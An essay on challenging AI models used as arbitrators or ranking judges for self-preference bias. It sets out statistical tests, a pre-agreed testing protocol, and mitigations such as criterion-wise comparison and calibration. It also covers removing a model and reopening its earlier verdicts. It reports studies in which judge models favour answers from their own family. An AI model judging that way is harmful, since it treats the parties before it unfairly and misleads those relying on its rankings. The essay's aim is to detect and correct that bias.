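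An institution that sells its own AI service should send challenges to another institution. The publisher of a ranking should name outside reviewers before it runs the comparison, because afterwards it would know which reviewers were likely to defend the result.

The developer and deployer would reply to the challenge in place of the arbitrator. The deployer could also withdraw the model without admitting bias, just as an arbitrator can resign without admitting it.

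### Why one verdict proves almost nothing

A single verdict for the judge's own model family is weak evidence of bias. Suppose that, in evenly matched comparisons, a fair judge favors each side half the time and a biased judge favors its own family 56.7% of the time. The 6.7-point difference is the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found in their four-family experiment. The biased judge is then only 1.13 times as likely as the fair one to favor its own family. Someone who initially put the chance of bias at 50% should raise it only to 53% after one such verdict.

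A party therefore needs many comparisons. The usual standard in research is a 5% risk of finding a bias in a fair judge and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent comparisons needed to meet it is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.567\times0.433}}{0.067}\right)^2 \approx 435$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much a single verdict varies for a fair judge and for a biased one, and 0.067 is the lift. An 80% chance of detection means that one biased judge in five would still pass with 435 comparisons.

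The number rises quickly if the bias is smaller or the standard stricter.

| What the test has to detect | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| A lift of 6.7 points over a known even split | 435 |
| A lift of 6.7 points over an unconnected judge's support, which the test must also measure | About 870 from each judge |
| That a lift of 6.7 points is larger than 3 points | About 1,420 |
| A lift of 3.4 points over a known even split | About 1,700 |

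The second row treats the two judges' verdicts as independent. If the judges decide the same pairs and often agree, they need fewer.

The party would need 435 different pairs, because the judge's repeated verdicts on the same text are nearly identical. Pairs that answer the same question also provide overlapping information. With five pairs per question and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the party would need 1.8 times as many pairs, or 783.

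Few parties could produce this evidence within an ordinary deadline, so most challenges would have to rest on disclosed ties. A tie in the Waivable Red tier should be enough to remove the judge unless the other side has expressly accepted it. For a tie in the Orange tier, the party would also have to meet the IBA's objective test, for example with evidence that unconnected judges decide the same cases differently.

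A party that objects to a leaning without any tie, as Ast and colleagues propose to allow, would depend entirely on testing.

### A test that both sides could accept

Both sides should agree on the test before they see any results. It could work as follows:

1. The committee fixes the number of pairs, the outside judges and the lift that would justify removal.
2. The institution collects pairs of submissions from closed cases similar to the dispute. One submission in each pair has the suspected tie to the judge and the other doesn't. It removes the names and leaves the text otherwise unchanged.
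3. The challenged judge decides each pair in both orders. A submission gets one point for winning both times and half a point if the verdicts differ.
4. At least three judges with no tie to either side decide the same pairs in the same way.
5. People who don't know where the submissions came from choose the better one in a random sample of pairs.
6. The judge also decides some pairs with an obvious winner, to check that it can recognise quality at all.

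The estimated bias is the challenged judge's support for the connected submissions minus the outside judges' average support for them. If the people in step 5 agree with the challenged judge, the difference may reflect real merit that the other models failed to detect.

The institution should keep a record of every test of each model version, including tests that showed no bias, because a fair judge can fail a test by chance. If twenty parties each tested a fair judge at the 5% significance level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them found a bias.

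Yang and colleagues used a cheaper design that doesn't need people to label every answer. Their 20 models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. The measure of self-preference is

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders when the other answer is equally good. For the baseline, the judge compares two equally good answers by other models, one of which the researchers have designated as the target, and $\rho_{\text{baseline}}$ is how often it picks the target in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest figure, −0.229.

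The baseline doesn't seem able to remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so the baseline comes to roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it favours. LongCat might pick its own answers because it favours bulleted lists and writes a lot of them, in which case it would also favour other answers written that way. Step 4 is necessary because having outside judges decide the same pairs would show whether LongCat's preference is unusual.

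The check in step 6 comes from the same study, which required judges to pick the clearly better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs. Seven of the 20 models failed. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of almost zero, but it chose correctly in only 51 of the 100 pairs, so it was probably guessing.

Scoring all the answers with the two models cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. For legal submissions, if three lawyers each spent an hour on each of 435 pairs at $300 an hour, the bill would be about $390,000. People should therefore label only a sample, and the institution should test each model version once for everyone who uses it.

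### Remedies short of removal

A biased judge may still be useful if the deployer can reduce its bias. Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of the five. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models with a strong bias, and the models remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first was less reliable and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

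Most of that improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The other three models improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Even LongCat still scored about 0.09, just above the 0.08 that the researchers allow for an objective judge.

Another approach, CaLLM, leaves the judge alone and corrects its confidence afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias for a group of comparisons $g$ as

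$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y-f \mid g,\ f\in I\right]\right|$$

Here $f$ is the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, $Y$ is 1 if a person preferred that answer and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is a band of confidence, such as 75% to 85%. Suppose the group consists of comparisons in which only the first answer came from the judge's model family. If the judge's confidence averages 80% in that band but people prefer the first answer only 70% of the time, the bias in that band is 10 percentage points. CaLLM estimates such gaps from human choices and adjusts the judge's confidence in later comparisons to close them. A verdict changes only if the adjustment moves the confidence across 50%.

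In tests on five sets of comparisons, the median reduction in error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. But the method needs many labels. The remaining family error was 2.6% on a set of 53,800 comparisons and 11.9% on a set of 709, and most arbitral institutions would have closer to 709. CaLLM also treats the human labels as correct, so it would preserve any bias in them.

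Neither method removes enough bias to settle a close ranking. If each reduced a lift of 6.7 points by the same percentage as in its study, comparing answers quality by quality would leave about 4.6 points and CaLLM about 3.6. Both are well above the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models near the top of AlpacaEval. The studies measure bias in different ways, so this estimate is rough, and the deployer should repeat the test after any correction.

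A deployer without human labels could pull each judge's scores towards those of the others. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to do this, which reduced the spread between judges by up to 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can strengthen a bias that most of the judges share, and can make an unusually accurate judge worse. It is therefore a poor answer to a party who claims that all the judges share a bias.

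Adding unconnected judges has a similar limit, since a panel reduces the effect of one member's bias but not of a bias all the members share. For a single important case, the best remedy is review by a human arbitrator who reaches a view before reading the model's verdict.

### Removal and earlier verdicts

If a correction fails the test, or the tie is too serious to correct, the committee should remove the model. In a pending case, the new judge should start from the parties' submissions and ignore everything the removed model wrote. An arbitral tribunal might decide not to repeat months of hearings to save money, but a replacement model can read the whole file in minutes. If a human arbitrator has already read the removed model's draft, that arbitrator may need to be replaced too.

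It is harder to decide whether to reopen earlier verdicts by the same model. The LCIA's rule leaves finished awards in place, which is sensible when one arbitrator has decided a few unrelated cases, but a model version may have decided thousands of similar cases with the same bias. Still, people need to be able to rely on a result, and courts give a losing party only a short time to contest an award.

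A reasonable compromise is to reopen a verdict only if the same version of the model decided it, with the same tie to a party and similar instructions, and the losing party could not have known about the problem. The institution should notify those losing parties, since they have no other way to find out. A party that received full disclosure and accepted the judge should not be able to reopen the verdict.

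Suppose one version of the model decided all 400 disputes in the earlier cloud company example, where the company won 92% of them, and the committee later finds that the model favoured the company. The 368 customers who lost then have a reason to ask for a rerun, which the company lacks in the 32 cases it lost. But rerunning only the 368 cases would help customers even if the new judge had the same leaning as the old one. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, between 5.2% and 14.7% of verdicts changed between repeated runs. At those rates, 19 to 54 of the 368 results would change by chance, all in the customers' favour.

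The institution should therefore run each case several times with more than one unconnected judge. If most of the new verdicts favour the customer, a human arbitrator should review the case before anyone changes the result. This would cost far less than rehearing all 368. The institution would still need a legal basis for reopening a binding award, so the parties' contract should provide one from the start.

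### Tactical challenges and second chances

Some parties challenge an arbitrator to cause delay or because they are losing. SIAC discourages this by charging a filing fee and letting the arbitrator continue during the challenge unless its registrar orders a pause. In the Singapore case *DLS v DLT*, a party challenged an arbitrator's independence before the ICC, twice before the local courts and again abroad. The High Court dismissed the repeated application and ordered the party to pay costs on a punitive scale, according to Pinsent Masons.

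A filing fee would be unfair to a customer with a $60 claim, so the institution should waive it for small disputes and recover the cost from whoever chose the model. A previous ruling on the same version of the model should count for less than it did in *DLS v DLT*. The party in that case had already argued the point and lost, whereas a new customer had no part in the earlier challenge and may have better evidence.

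Publishing the rulings on challenges would help both sides. The LCIA has published 84 of its own and says that giving reasons deters frivolous challenges. Published rulings would be useful to more people than they are in arbitration, because a ruling about a model version matters to everyone who uses it, while only a few parties may appoint any given arbitrator.

Delay is a weaker tactic against a model judge because a replacement can decide the case the same day. Shopping for a favourable judge is a bigger danger. For example, if the five models in a pool would favour a company in 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of close cases, a random draw gives the company an average chance of 50% of winning a close case. If it can get the two least favourable models removed, its chance rises to 55%. If each side removes the model it likes least, the average stays at 50%.

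Each party could be allowed to reject one model without giving reasons, before the judge is drawn. A customer would then not have to prove a bias. Such a right would be much harder to justify with human arbitrators, who are expensive to replace. A company that has tested every model would still know better which one to reject than a customer who has tested none, so the institution should publish its own test results for each model.

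A party should have less freedom to challenge a model judge after the verdict than before it. In an evenly balanced case, a party that could demand one independent rerun whenever it lost would win 75% of the time. Even if a rerun costs only a few cents, the losing party should have to show a serious conflict of interest or a bias that meets the threshold fixed before the test.
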